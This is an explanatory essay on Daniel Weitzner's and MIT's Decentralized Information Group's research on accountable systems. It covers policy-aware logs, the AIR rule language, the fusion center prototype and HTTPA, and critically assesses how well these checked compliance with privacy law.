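# Daniel Weitzner's research on accountable systems at MIT's Decentralized Information Group

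## What problem was the group trying to solve, and what did it mean by accountability?

Accountable systems are computer systems that record how people and organisations use information, so that someone can later find breaches of the rules and identify who is responsible. Most computer security instead relies on access control, which uses passwords, permissions and encryption to determine in advance who may see a file. Through the later 2000s, Daniel Weitzner, a lawyer and internet policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that access control could no longer protect privacy by itself. He and a group of computer scientists set out to design accountable systems to supplement it.

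### The group and its projects

Weitzner co-founded the Decentralized Information Group, part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and directed it while the accountability work developed. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, helped lead the group and also directed the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards. Weitzner was also W3C's policy director for technology and society. The group said it coordinated its work closely with W3C, and its designs reflect that connection, since they almost always start from web standards.

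The group developed its ideas under three grants from the US National Science Foundation. The Policy Aware Web began in October 2004 as a joint project with the laboratory of James Hendler, a computer scientist then at the University of Maryland. It was still about access. People would publish rules for who may see what, and software would check each visitor against them. A presentation on the W3C site gives the example of a troop that may make photographs of girls winning awards public only if the parents allow it.

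The group's focus shifted from access to use with the Transparent Accountable Datamining Initiative (TAMI), for which MIT received $1.37 million from September 2005, according to the grant database Grantome. The investigators included Weitzner, Berners-Lee and two MIT computer scientists, Hal Abelson and Gerald Sussman. The project Theory and Practice of Accountable Systems followed in October 2008, led by MIT with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, by then Hendler's university, as subcontractor. According to the MIT Decentralized Information Group's *Theory and Practice of Accountable Systems*, the project aimed to engineer accountable systems at scale, determine when their verdicts are reliable, and find out how attackers could manipulate them. Weitzner (2008), in *Accountable Systems Research Project*, also listed funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

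Weitzner mostly contributed the argument. He was first author of the two papers that set out the programme, and he presented it to lawyers and officials. Colleagues such as Lalana Kagal and Chris Hanson did much of the engineering, along with students. Weitzner did not co-write any of the papers from 2009 to 2011 that the group lists under the third grant; he had left for government, and in 2011 he became the White House's deputy chief technology officer for internet policy.

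### Why control of access fails

Weitzner, Abelson, Berners-Lee, Hendler, Sussman and the Yale cryptographer Joan Feigenbaum made the full case for accountability in *Information Accountability* (2008). They began by arguing that restricting access to one copy of a fact achieves little if the fact is available elsewhere on the web or if software can infer it from other public facts. They found the same failure in copyright. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote in early 2007 that copy protection on digital music had not worked, and Apple then began selling tracks without it that carried the buyer's name. Buyers could copy these tracks freely, but if a track spread across the internet, Apple could identify who had bought it.

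In the central example, Alice has a three-year-old with a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it, searches the web and joins online groups for parents. She then applies for a job and is turned down. She suspects that a background check found what she had been reading and marked her as likely to bring high family health costs.

"Information Accountability" argues that the rule protecting Alice should govern what an employer may do with the information, whoever holds it and however it got out, because the harm came from the employer's decision. A policy of secrecy would focus on how the information got out: whether the bookshop promised confidentiality, whether someone lurked in the chat room, or whether Alice should have read the privacy policies. But Alice may be happy for people to know about her interest in the illness, and if she has to hide it, she loses the company of other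 parents.

In the example, though, Alice only suspects what the employer relied on. A usage rule doesn't help her unless she can find out, and the paper's legal model is meant to address that problem.

That model is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the US Congress passed in 1970 to govern credit bureaus. The Act puts few limits on what data a bureau may collect or how it analyses the data to produce a credit score, but it does restrict how the results are used. Lenders and employers may use them for credit and employment decisions, but nobody may use them for marketing. Consumers can see their own files. A lender or employer who decides against someone must justify the decision with the specific data behind it. The consumer can then demand a correction, and a bureau that fails to make one faces stiff penalties. A similar duty in Alice's case would force the employer to name the web records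 behind the refusal.

*Information Accountability* calls the Act a success because of its age and because it covers nearly every American adult. The paper gives no figures for how often bureaus make mistakes or employers break the rules. Credit bureaus are also an easy case because regulators know who they are, whereas anybody with a search engine can look up Alice.

### Why consent was not enough

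One alternative was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a W3C standard that let websites publish their privacy policies in a form browsers could read, so that users could accept or refuse each request for their data. Weitzner had been responsible for P3P at W3C, according to CircleID's *Daniel J. Weitzner*. The 2008 paper nonetheless argues that P3P is insufficient. Even if fully implemented, it would ask users to make a choice at every request, and choices that covered all later uses of the data, by the collector and by third parties, would overwhelm them. Users would be agreeing in advance to complex policies whose results they could not predict, and they would have little reason to take the trouble unless they could get redress when something went wrong.

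This argument is more about human attention than about software, and it holds up well. Alice could not have refused consent to a background check she did not know would happen. In *Architecture of Accountable Systems*, Weitzner (2008) concluded from P3P that technical tools can help carry out public policy but cannot replace it, a lesson that also applies to his own programme.

### Transparency, accountability and the design

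*Transparent Accountable Data Mining* (2006), by Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, had already defined the two main terms. *Transparency* means that a system keeps a history of what people and programs did with data and inferred from it, and that authorised parties, possibly including the general public, can examine that history. *Accountability* means that one can check whether those actions and inferences followed the policies that govern them, so a complete log with no written rules would give transparency but not accountability.

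Some breaches happen only when data is used, so controls at the point of collection can't catch them and the check has to come later. The hardest case in the 2006 paper is accurate information that is lawfully held but then used for a forbidden purpose, as when police use airline screening data to arrest a man over unpaid child support.

The design in the 2008 paper has three parts:

- **Policy-aware logs.** Each computer that handles the data keeps a record of transactions. Weitzner (2007), in *Beyond Secrecy*, describes it as an ordinary database log with additions: where the data came from, how people used it, and which rules apply. Cryptography would serve mainly to stop anyone altering the log, and less to hide its contents.
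- **A policy language.** Organisations need a common way to write rules so that a program can apply them to the logs. The authors expected shared vocabularies to grow up piecemeal and thought some incompatibility tolerable, since human societies also live with overlapping and contradictory rules. The group's own language was AIR (Accountability In RDF).
- **Reasoning tools.** These programs apply the rules to the log and help a user answer questions such as whether a given purpose is allowed for a given piece of data.

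RDF, the format underneath all this, is a W3C standard for stating facts. Each statement has a subject, a predicate and an object, much like a very short sentence. A record of one of Alice's purchases might look like this:

| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Order 17 | buyer | Alice |
| Order 17 | topic | childhood illness |
| Order 17 | source | the bookshop's sales database |
| Order 17 | collected for | delivery |

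The last two rows show *provenance*, which is where a piece of information came from and what people have done to it. A program could use the last row to apply a rule that forbids employers to use delivery records. In real RDF the names are web addresses, so "Alice" would be a unique address, and two organisations that use the same address mean the same person. A program can then combine their facts even if the organisations never agreed on a database design.

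A format that makes data easy for programs to join also makes it easy for them to draw inferences about people. The group's own technology would therefore worsen a problem that its research was partly meant to address. Weitzner and colleagues gave this ease of inference as a reason why the new web of data would need far more transparency.

### The rival approach: computing without looking

Other researchers wanted to make the data safe to analyse in the first place. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations compute a joint result without showing one another their records. Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, adds random noise to the answers that a database gives. Take two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's record. A method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

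Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether Alice's record is in the data.

The guarantee is attractive because it is mathematical and does not depend on an honest analyst, an alert regulator or a victim with the money to sue. Accountability relies on consequences after the harm, but Alice would surely prefer not to lose the job in the first place.

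In *Access Control Considered Harmful*, Weitzner (2007) replied by supposing that such methods succeed in defining a zone where analysis is safe. He then asked how anyone would know that use stays inside that zone over time and across an institution, and what rules apply outside it. The guarantee covers a computation's output and cannot show whether a later use was lawful.

The 2006 paper had given further reasons. Nobody had yet shown that private computation worked at the scale of government data mining. Private computation also requires a numerical definition of privacy, while the law often depends on judgement, such as whether the police have "probable cause" for a wiretap. Whether a use of data is lawful can depend on facts that emerge only after the query. A citizen whom the state acts against also wants to know that the facts were accurate, and hiding them does not establish that.

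The point about scale has weakened. A Grantome record of Feigenbaum's later research describes a 2014 system that preserved privacy and accountability while finding which phones appear in the records of several cell towers, a method the FBI has used. The system was efficient and usable in early experiments. The points about law still hold, but they show only that private computation is not enough on its own, and Weitzner and colleagues accepted that it is necessary in some settings.

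Accountability also has limits, as one of Weitzner's own examples in his talk *Beyond Secrecy* shows. Researchers running a computer vision experiment at Berkeley filmed female Iranian students protesting against their government and put the images on the web. Many of the students had family in Iran, and the images put those relatives at grave risk. Rules in California about how the images may be used do not bind the Iranian state. Weitzner concluded that access control is still vital for anonymity and for sensitive records.

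### Does accountability mean keeping more data about people?

A system that records every use of personal data raises an obvious worry, because it creates more personal data. In his 2005 talk *Transparency and Accountability*, Weitzner called this the "transparency paradox", meaning that people may have to accept greater exposure of their information to protect their privacy. The 2008 paper states that holding data users responsible requires retaining the data needed to do so.

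Part of the answer is that the logs record the actions of people who look up personal data. An entry showing that an employer looked up Alice on a certain day reveals more about the employer than about her. But it still names her, and if nobody can alter the log, nobody can remove her name from it.

*Accountability in Computing* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2020) offers a different answer, that accountability need not mean identifying and tracking everyone. When Jane pays in a shop with her neighbour Mary's credit card, the shopkeeper does not need to know who she is, because the card issuer is legally bound to pay once it approves the sale. The example shows that a system can do without some identification, but not that it keeps less data, since the issuer still has a record of the purchase.

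A better reply to the objection is that systems can log selectively. If a doctor opens another practice's files in an emergency, the system can record her identity and stated reason, and auditors can review those exceptional cases. The objection is still reasonable for routine activity, as the group later acknowledged. Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues wrote in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (2011) that nobody wants every mouse click recorded and examined, but that it is unclear how to prove compliance without such a record. At the least, the logs need access control.

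### From checking to punishment

The 2011 paper, by Feigenbaum, Hendler, Aaron Jaggard, Weitzner and Rebecca Wright, also changed the definition of accountability. In 2006 the term had meant that one can check. By November 2008 Weitzner's project page said that "actions get tied to consequences". The 2011 paper adopts a formal definition that Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright had worked out: someone is accountable with respect to a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is a positive probability that they are, or could be, punished.

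Accountability in this model depends on what counts as punishment. The model treats what happens in a system as a sequence of events and gives each person a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a sequence leaves them. A violator has been punished if the actual sequence leaves them worse off than the same sequence with the violation and everything it caused removed.

Suppose Bob steals a rare book, crashes his car, sells the book to Alice for $5,000 and wins $10,000 in a lottery. A penalty punishes the theft only if it leaves Bob worse off than if he had not stolen the book. Without the theft, he would not have made the sale, but he would still have crashed his car and won the lottery. A $3,000 fine would therefore not count as punishment, because it would leave him $2,000 ahead. The penalty must also result from the violation, so charging Bob $25,000 every time Alice buys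 a book would not count either, even though it would hurt him.

The model doesn't require anyone to know who Bob is. It also allows for automatic punishment, in which the violation itself leaves the violator worse off. For example, in a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders who misstate what the item is worth to them reduce their own expected gain, even if nobody else finds out. A system could therefore meet the 2011 definition without anybody checking anything, whereas the 2006 definition doesn't require punishment.

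The authors saw that this definition stretches the ordinary meaning of "accountability", which suggests giving an account of oneself, and they proposed "deterrence" as a possible name for the general idea. But the definition requires only "some positive probability", so a one-in-a-million chance of a fine would satisfy it and deter hardly anyone. In the award abstract for the 2008 grant, in CPS-VO's *CT-M*, the key hypothesis to test is that people behave better when they expect others to notice a breach.

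## How does a program check whether a use of data followed the law?

Someone has to find a misuse of data before anyone can face consequences for it. In their 2006 paper, Weitzner and colleagues used an invented case about airline passenger screening to work out how a program might help find misuse.

### The airline screening scenario

John Doe flies from New York to Chicago in June 2004. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, later uses his booking to test a screening programme. The test combines the airline's record with data from a commercial vendor and a government list of suspected terrorists, and Doe matches an entry on the list. Because of a clerical error, the airline's record gives only his city and state, and the vendor links his name to several addresses. Nobody can tell whether he is the man on the list, and no officer can ask him because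 he has already flown.

A TSA employee alerts the Joint Terrorism Task Force in New York. Agents there research a John Doe of Main Street and find nothing connecting him to terrorism. But a state website shows that he owes a large amount of child support, which can be a federal crime. A warrant is issued, and officers arrest him.

The paper finds three kinds of violation in this story:

- Officials act on false facts. The John Doe who flew is not the John Doe who lives on Main Street.
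- The TSA shares data improperly. It may pass on information about a person only if there is a reasonable belief that the person is related to terrorism.
- The task force uses data for a forbidden purpose. The TSA collected the data to find terrorists, and the rules do not let agents use it to pursue child support.

Weitzner and colleagues thought existing commercial audit tools could handle false facts and improper sharing. A check for forbidden purposes has to come later, because there is no breach until someone uses the data for one. In *Policy Aware Systems*, Weitzner (2007) described use as "often the only logical evaluation point".

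The program checks a use of data after the data is collected, but not necessarily after any harm is done. In the 2006 design, the check runs when an official proposes an adverse step such as an arrest, which is early enough to stop it.

### From a log to a proof

The design starts with a log of what each agency did. The group assumed that agencies would keep their logs in XML, a common format for structured data, and wrote a fictional log for Doe's case. A standard conversion tool can turn each entry into RDF facts, for example that a search took place on a certain date and concerned John Henry Doe.

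The group wrote two versions of the log. One strings together the records of several agencies, and the other, a "cleansed" version, assumes that some system has already organised those records. According to MIT CSAIL's *Transparent Accountable Data Mining Initiative (TAMI)*, the cleansed version contains more of the required information. An auditor with only the raw records would have to find the missing information.

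Three components then work on the facts:

- A reasoner applies rules to the facts and draws conclusions. The group used cwm, a general-purpose RDF program by Berners-Lee. It works by forward chaining, which means that it finds the rules whose conditions match the known facts, adds their conclusions as new facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.
- A truth maintenance system stores each conclusion with the facts and rules on which it depends, and records where the facts came from.
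- A proof generator tries to show, at critical moments such as a transfer or an arrest, that the rules permit the proposed use.

The truth maintenance system lets officials undo a conclusion when a fact behind it turns out to be false. Suppose the program concludes that officers should stop Doe at the airport, partly because he is listed as living on Main Street. Officers can ask him to prove his address without revealing the one they have. If he shows a different address, the program withdraws the false one and every conclusion that can't be supported without it, and Doe can board. A database that stored only "stop Doe" would not show that the decision depended on his address.

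To detect a forbidden purpose, a program needs a log that records how each step led to the next, so that it can connect Doe's arrest with the flight. A proof that he owes the money would not show this connection. It would rest on the state's record of the debt and on where he and the child live, and it would omit the passenger data, which only explains why agents looked him up. In the sample log in Weitzner's slides, the entry for the warrant request identifies the earlier record it derives from, which had gone to the US marshals.

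In 2006 much of this was still a plan. The group had sample data in RDF and had run one rule in cwm. It intended to write policies for checking that agencies had lawfully collected and used every supporting fact in a proof, but cwm could not yet produce proofs in the required format.

### The child support rule

The rule the group ran was a version of the federal child support law. The group wrote it in Notation 3 (N3), a compact way of writing RDF that also allows rules. An N3 rule has the form `{ conditions } => { conclusion }`, and a name that starts with a question mark, such as `?X`, is a variable that can stand for anything. The group tested the rule on an invented father called Joe.

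| Condition in the rule | Fact supplied |
|---|---|
| ?X is a person with an outstanding child support obligation | Joe has one, numbered 05-CIV-NY-223 |
| The obligation is greater than 1,000 | It is 1,500 |
| ?X owes it to ?Y, who is a child | Joe owes it to Sue, a child |
| ?X and ?Y live in different states | Joe lives in New York and Sue in Massachusetts |

Every condition matches, so cwm concludes that Joe is a "DeadbeatDad", the rule's name for an offender. The derivation is valid, but it does not establish the offence. The statute, as the paper quotes it, requires that a person *wilfully* fails to support a child in another state, and that the debt either exceeds $5,000 or has gone unpaid for more than a year. Let W mean that the failure is wilful, S that parent and child live in different states, T the time unpaid and A the amount. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the two tests are:

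Statute: W ∧ S ∧ (T > 1 year ∨ A > $5,000)

Rule: S ∧ (A > $1,000)

Joe owes less than $5,000, and the facts do not show how long he has owed it or why he has not paid. He may still be guilty if he has wilfully withheld the money for over a year. The rule also misses some offenders, such as a father who meets the statute's test because he has wilfully left $800 unpaid for three years.

This early illustration was meant to test whether N3 could represent a law at all, but it also shows why correct reasoning and correct translation need separate checks. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the rule, but someone has to compare the rule with the statute to discover that the rule has 1,000 where Congress wrote 5,000.

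A programmer could easily fix the threshold and add the time limit. But a payment record does not show whether Joe's failure to pay was wilful, so someone has to judge why he did not pay and enter the answer as a fact.

According to MIT CSAIL's project diary, the exercise was an important first step in determining that the group "could convert any law into N3". One short statute is weak evidence for that, especially one that Weitzner and colleagues described as using "near mathematical logic". The rule also tests whether Joe broke the law, whereas an accountable system needs to test whether the agents did. By the diary's own account, the group's first rules would not answer either of the project's two main questions.

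The law on what agents may do was harder to write down. The US Privacy Act contains more than 20 rules about what data an agency may collect and what it must disclose about its sources and its decisions to share. The group found that a program would have to fetch information from other sources before it could apply some of these rules. Checking the TSA's transfer to the task force required laws this complex.

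### How AIR works

In August 2007 the group decided to move to a language with built-in dependency tracking, modelled on AMORD, a rule language that Sussman and others had published in 1977. The new language was called AIR, short for "AMORD In RDF" in the group's 2008 and 2009 specifications. Weitzner wrote the 2008 overview of AIR with Kagal and Hanson (reference list, MIT CSAIL, *AIR Web Rule Language*, 2009).

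MIT CSAIL's *Scenario 0* is a small test case for this kind of check. At nine on a Monday morning, Sam, a student, gets extra time for a paper by claiming to be ill in bed. A teaching assistant looks at MIT's door-card log and finds that Sam entered the computer science laboratory at 9:45. The professor files a disciplinary complaint that cites the log. The scenario assumes a policy under which door-card data may be the basis for an adverse consequence only in a criminal investigation.

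In plain words, an AIR policy for this case could look like this:

```
Rule 1
  pattern:      U is a use of door-card data against a person
  action:       activate Rule 2

Rule 2
  pattern:      the purpose of U is a criminal investigation
  action:       assert that U complies with the policy
  alternative:  assert that U does not comply with the policy
```

A *pattern* is a set of facts with gaps, and the reasoner searches the log for facts that fill them. An *action* either adds a new fact or activates another rule. Rule 2 is *nested* inside Rule 1, so it applies only to uses that involve door cards. The complaint against Sam matches Rule 1. Its purpose is a disciplinary hearing, so it does not match the pattern in Rule 2, and the alternative marks the complaint as a breach.

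The alternative relies on the assumption that whatever the reasoner has not found is false, which can be wrong. Kagal, Jacobi and Khandelwal (2011) explain in *Gasping for AIR* that the reasoner first fires every rule whose pattern matches, then temporarily "closes the world" by making this assumption and fires the alternatives. A police detective who forgot to record a purpose would therefore get the same verdict as the professor. If a failed pattern matches at a later stage, the reasoner also activates the main action but does not cancel the alternative, so the detective's use could end up marked as both compliant and non-compliant.

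AIR's designers also provided for *goal rules*. An ordinary rule fires when a known fact matches its pattern, whereas a goal rule fires when something the program has to establish matches it. With goal rules, the program could look up the purpose of a use only when a question about compliance depended on it, which narrows the search. The 2009 specification still mentions goal rules but no longer lists them among the types of rule.

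Policies written by different organisations can refer to one another, because every AIR rule can have its own web address. Kagal and colleagues give the example of Florida's public records law, whose exceptions depend on the rules of whichever agency holds the record. A policy writer who does not fully trust someone else's rules can run them separately and adopt only selected conclusions. Kagal and colleagues also worked out that, for a fixed policy, the computation grows at most polynomially with the number of facts, so long logs are manageable in principle. For a fixed set of facts, it can grow exponentially with the size of the policy.

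The group wrote an AIR version of a Massachusetts disability discrimination law, which covers a case close to Alice's. One rule selects requests for a benefit made by people in the state. A nested rule marks a refusal as non-compliant if the recorded reason falls under health information. The policy would flag the employer's refusal of Alice over her child's illness, but only if the employer's log recorded the real reason.

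### Who decides what a justification shows

AIR automatically produces a justification for every conclusion. While it reasons, the program records which rule fired, which facts matched, and which earlier conclusions supplied those facts. It then works backwards from the final conclusion, collecting everything that conclusion depends on. In Sam's case, the justification would trace the verdict back to the two rules, the complaint and the door-log entry.

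A full record of this kind is hard to read, so the person who writes a rule can attach an English sentence with gaps for names and values, which the reasoner fills in. The language does not check whether the wording fits the rule's pattern. If the sentence for Rule 2 described it as testing for "a legitimate investigation", a reader who saw only that sentence would think the policy looser than it is.

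Authors can also remove steps from the justification. A *hidden rule* does not appear in it at all, while an *elided rule*, a later addition, appears only as its English description. In an example from Kagal and colleagues, Bob shows his conference photographs to people Carol trusts, based on a score she calculates for each acquaintance. The full justification for letting Joe see a picture shows that his score is above 70. If Bob marks the rule as elided, the justification omits the score.

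In *Using Dependency Tracking to Provide Explanations for Policy Management*, Kagal gave two reasons for such editing: explanations can be too long, and they can reveal too much about the policy. In Doe's case, an agency might need to hide part of the explanation of why officers stopped him, because the full version could expose a classified watch list.

The language also lets an author replace the automatic justification with one written by hand, and the 2009 specification shows how to credit a conclusion to "a completely different rule" from the one that produced it. This may be harmless when the substitute states the same reasoning more simply, but it could also conceal from Doe that the passenger data played any part in his arrest.

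An edited justification is weak evidence when the body under review also wrote the policy. To address this, an independent auditor can get the original log and rules and run the reasoner on them again, without the edits. This is practical because the reasoner takes the addresses of a log and a policy as its input, but the auditor needs a right of access to both.

At first, even unedited justifications did not clearly explain verdicts that came from alternative rules, as Sam's did. Kagal's 2008 talk lists an "unhelpful explanation generated for alternative rule" among the problems still to solve. The 2011 version records when the reasoner starts treating anything it has not found as false, and links that step to the data considered up to then. A reader can at least see that the verdict depends on something the program did not find.

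### Laws that turn on judgement

Weitzner and colleagues objected to private computation on the ground that privacy law often depends on what is reasonable, but the same objection applies to their own rules. The TSA could share Doe's data only on a reasonable belief that he was related to terrorism. A program can check whether the employee recorded a belief and what facts it was based on, but no N3 pattern determines whether a common name and an incomplete address make that belief reasonable. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that ordinary audit tools could handle improper sharing.

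The group knew about the problem. *Technical Challenges*, an August 2008 list from MIT CSAIL, includes the question of whether a program can tell if an inference from data is reasonable. Another item concerns rules that allow any use "compatible with" the reason for collecting the data. In a real case, a law enforcement agency kept a letter that accused one of its employees of illegal drug activity, and later used it to investigate the person who wrote it. The second use turned out to be impermissible, but the group's system would have classed both as criminal law enforcement because the category in the rule was too coarse to distinguish them.

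Other items on the list involve laws that change or conflict. An audit must use the version of a rule that was in force on the date of the transaction. Courts in different regions may read the same statute differently. A record's legal category can also change because of an outside event, as when a foreign national becomes a permanent resident and gains extra protection. Programmers can handle much of this with dates, places and an order of priority, as long as someone keeps the rules up to date.

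In *Prototyping Fusion Center Information Sharing* (2011), Waterman and Wang dealt with the translation problem partly by coding rules in the order of the statute, with legal citations, so that lawyers could check them. They observed that legislators negotiate laws and that the results do not generally follow formal logic. Translation was still a research problem in December 2025, when a workshop published the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025).

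The group answers the objection by having the program help a person make the judgment, in keeping with the reasoning tools of *Information Accountability*. In *Accountable Information Usage in Fusion Center Information Sharing Environments*, a project on data sharing between police and intelligence agencies, MIT CSAIL expected software to approve some transfers automatically and in other cases to give "a human decisionmaker reasoning support". In Doe's case, the program could gather the name match, the missing address and the text of the sharing rule, and a supervisor could then decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

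This is a good answer for a single case. The supervisor gets the relevant facts without searching the records of several agencies, and the decision becomes part of the log. It is less convincing for millions of transactions, because every rule that requires judgement creates work for people. The 2008 list includes the question of how to store such decisions for reuse, for instance a ruling that the TSA's purpose of securing planes includes counterterrorism. Reuse would work for the meaning of a term, but whether a belief was reasonable depends on the facts of each case.

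Policy authors would also have to allow for doubt. AIR's standard vocabulary has terms for "compliant" and "non-compliant" but none for "undecided", so an author who relies on the alternative treats an undecided case as a breach. Reviewers must also be able to question the human judgement. The fusion center project promised analysts that nobody would second-guess their "well-informed decision", which is hard to reconcile with accountability. If a reviewer may not question whether the TSA employee's belief was reasonable, the audit can confirm only that the employee recorded one.

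## What was built, and how well did it work?

The fusion center project produced a working prototype, the group's fullest attempt to apply real statutes to realistic data. Fusion centers are places where US state and federal agencies cooperate on terrorism, crime and emergencies. When an analyst in Maryland sends a document to a colleague in Massachusetts, at least two sets of rules apply. One limits what the sender may release, and the other limits what the recipient may view or store. K. Krasnow Waterman, a lawyer and former government technology manager, and Samuel Wang, then a doctoral student in the group, built a program that checks a proposed transfer against such rules. MIT CSAIL lists Kagal and Weitzner as the project's contacts, but neither co-wrote the paper on the prototype.

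### Sharing police records between states

A user picks a sender, a document and a recipient on a web page. The program fetches the facts about each from wherever they are stored and passes them to cwm with the AIR rules. Each organisation can therefore keep its staff profiles, documents and policies on its own servers.

The three test memos were a request for information about a possible criminal suspect and the replies to it. Facts about the suspect are embedded in the file as RDF. For an offender named Robert B. Guy, they include the Maryland statute he was convicted under, its 20-year maximum sentence, his five-year sentence, and the fact that he is on parole.

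Maryland law lets a criminal justice agency request a criminal record only for its work as such an agency, or to hire and retain staff. The purpose of a request is not in any database, so the program prompts the user for it. The program can't verify the answer, but an auditor could later compare it with what the agency did.

Waterman and Wang ran all six scenarios they had planned, then tried unplanned combinations of people, documents and policies. They report correct results in both cases. In the 2006 work, the group had given the reasoner only the facts it needed. This time the researchers included many irrelevant facts and rules, and the program still picked out the relevant ones. However, the researchers judged the results themselves and describe no comparison with outside lawyers' answers.

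They also warned that the results are correct only if the rules are. The Massachusetts law on releasing criminal records shows how hard that is to check. Let F mean that someone was convicted of a crime punishable by five years or more, T that they were convicted of any crime and sentenced to prison, and C that they are now serving a sentence or on parole. The sentence that Waterman and Wang quote from the law allows two readings:

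(F ∨ T) ∧ C

F ∨ (T ∧ C)

Someone who finished a sentence for a serious crime years ago meets the second test but not the first. Guy meets both because he is on parole, so a scenario using his record would not reveal that the programmer had chosen the wrong reading.

The program first displays the verdict in one sentence. A "Why?" button opens the full justification, and a "Lawyer" view shortens it to nearly grammatical sentences. Each gives a requirement, the fact that meets or fails it, and the citation for that part of the law. A lawyer could use this view to check a rule against the statute without reading code.

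A typical run involved 27 facts about the sender, 25 about the recipient, 6 about the document, and 35 rules, which makes 141,750 possible combinations. The program took between 10 and 60 seconds. That is too slow for border screening, which handles millions of transactions a day, but the fusion centers the researchers consulted produced few enough reports that they could wait.

In one scenario, a tag that should have identified the recipient as a member of a criminal justice agency was malformed. The program could not use the tag, but it went on to a later rule and correctly found that he could receive anything available to the public. Waterman and Wang present this as evidence that broken data need not stop the system. The error was harmless because the fallback gave the recipient fewer rights than the tag would have. If the broken tag had instead marked a record as sealed, a program that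 treats missing facts as false could have approved an illegal release.

The researchers showed the prototype to fusion center analysts and intelligence managers, and most reacted well. One supervisor of analysts objected that managers could use it to question whether individual analysts knew and followed the rules, but thought it would help with another state's laws. Analysts at a demonstration the next day wanted to start using the staff profiles immediately. These were reactions to a demonstration, so they don't show how analysts would behave if the program checked their daily work.

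A second phase of the work was for the US Department of Homeland Security. MIT CSAIL's *Accountable Information Usage in Distributed Information Sharing Enviroments Project* lists three problems that existing technology could not readily solve: scale, approximation, and validation and reporting. Waterman and Wang had already asked how an accountable system should handle incomplete information, since people often have to make decisions without all the facts.

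### What a log must contain

The prototype checked proposed transfers, so it could ask the user for a missing fact, but an auditor working months later may have only the log. In *Log Design for Accountability* (2013), Butin, Chicote and Le Métayer, researchers at the French institute Inria who were not part of the MIT group, studied what such a log needs. They used a different policy language and wrote a program to check logs against policies written in it.

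In one example, a bank owes a customer two letters. One, due by 30 May, says that a new card is ready. The other, due by 28 May, contains the card's PIN. The log shows that the bank posted one letter on 26 May, but not which one. An auditor examines the log on 29 May. The bank has complied so far if the letter contained the PIN, but has missed the 28 May deadline if it was about the card, so the auditor can't decide whether the bank has complied.

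The bank could fix this by numbering each duty and recording that number with the action that fulfils it. The fictional log in John Doe's case had such links. Without them, even a log of every event may not be enough.

Other cases need information from outside the bank. If a text message never arrives, the log has to include the bank's exchange with the phone company to show who was at fault. Whether the bank is liable also depends on whether it promised to send the message or to deliver it. In a suspected fraud, the bank may have to share the customer's details with the card company despite having agreed not to. The log then needs evidence of the emergency, and a person usually has to review it.

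Butin and colleagues recommend that organisations log only what the rules require an auditor to check, because a larger log exposes more about customers if it leaks. This is a better answer to the "transparency paradox" than a general promise to log selectively, since the rules determine what to record. However, it works only for breaches that someone has thought of in advance, and they accept that an investigation into an unforeseen attack may need much more information.

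### Sending the rules with the data

A log inside one organisation also can't record what happens after the data leaves. *HTTPa* (Seneviratne and Kagal, 2010) proposed an extension of HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to exchange data. Oshani Seneviratne, a graduate student in the group, developed it into a doctoral thesis under Berners-Lee and Kagal, with Weitzner on the thesis committee.

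HTTPA, or HTTP with Accountability, attaches usage rules to a piece of data and records each transfer. Seneviratne (2014), in *Accountable Systems*, uses the example of a patient called Peter, whose doctor refers him to a specialist at another hospital. Suppose that the specialist's software requests Peter's record directly:

1. The software requests the record, and an identity service confirms who the specialist is.
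2. The first hospital's server sends back the usage rule, which allows use for treatment only.
3. The specialist's software replies that it accepts the rule.
4. The server checks that the reply matches the rule and sends the record.
5. The server adds a log entry with the specialist's identity, the time, the stated purpose and the rule.

When the specialist writes a new record based on the old one, the software marks the new record as derived from the original and copies the rule to it. Peter can later press an "Audit" button to follow this chain and see who used his information.

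A network of independent computers, called peers, stores the log entries, with each entry copied to several peers. If one operator deletes an entry, that computer's copy no longer matches the others. The medical records themselves are not on the network, but a log entry can still reveal sensitive information, such as that a cancer specialist opened Peter's file. The health records system encrypts its entries for this reason, but Seneviratne acknowledged that the operator of a peer could read unencrypted ones.

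Seneviratne tested the network on PlanetLab, a worldwide set of computers for research. A script sent one read request and one write request every second for 24 hours. Writing took longer because the network first had to find the latest version of an entry. The number of computers fell from 100 to 78 during the test, as some restarted or ran out of resources, but response times did not change noticeably, so the design copes well with losing computers. However, two requests per second is a light load for a system meant for the whole web, and Seneviratne had not tested it under very heavy use. For the health records demonstration, the logs were on 300 PlanetLab servers, according to MIT News' *Who's using your data?*.

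In that demonstration, 25 volunteers created health profiles, mostly without real details, and chose who could use each sensitive item and for what purpose. Seneviratne then simulated events such as prescriptions and referrals, including a deliberate misuse in which a pharmacist sent the patient's list of medicines to a marketing firm.

The volunteers looked at the audit logs, and 21 liked being able to see how authorised people had used their data. Eighteen agreed that the events the system had flagged were privacy violations. Asked to imagine being health workers whose patients could audit them, 16 said they would use the system, and the rest said they would do so only if the law required it.

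The study shows that people can understand such a log and that many would want one. The thesis abstract also says that doctors "obtained easier access to the records", but the study describes no doctors using the system. The misuse was also easy to find, because the system only had to compare recorded uses with the patient's choices. A pharmacist who entered "treatment" as the purpose could have escaped notice.

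### When the recipient does not cooperate

HTTPA is voluntary. By default, a server sends nothing to software that does not accept the usage rules, but the protocol does not prevent misuse once a recipient has the data. In Seneviratne's example, a photographer posts a picture with a rule against commercial use. Bob, who works for an advertising company, accepts the rule, edits the picture and reposts it with the rule attached. His colleague Carol downloads it and puts it in an advertisement.

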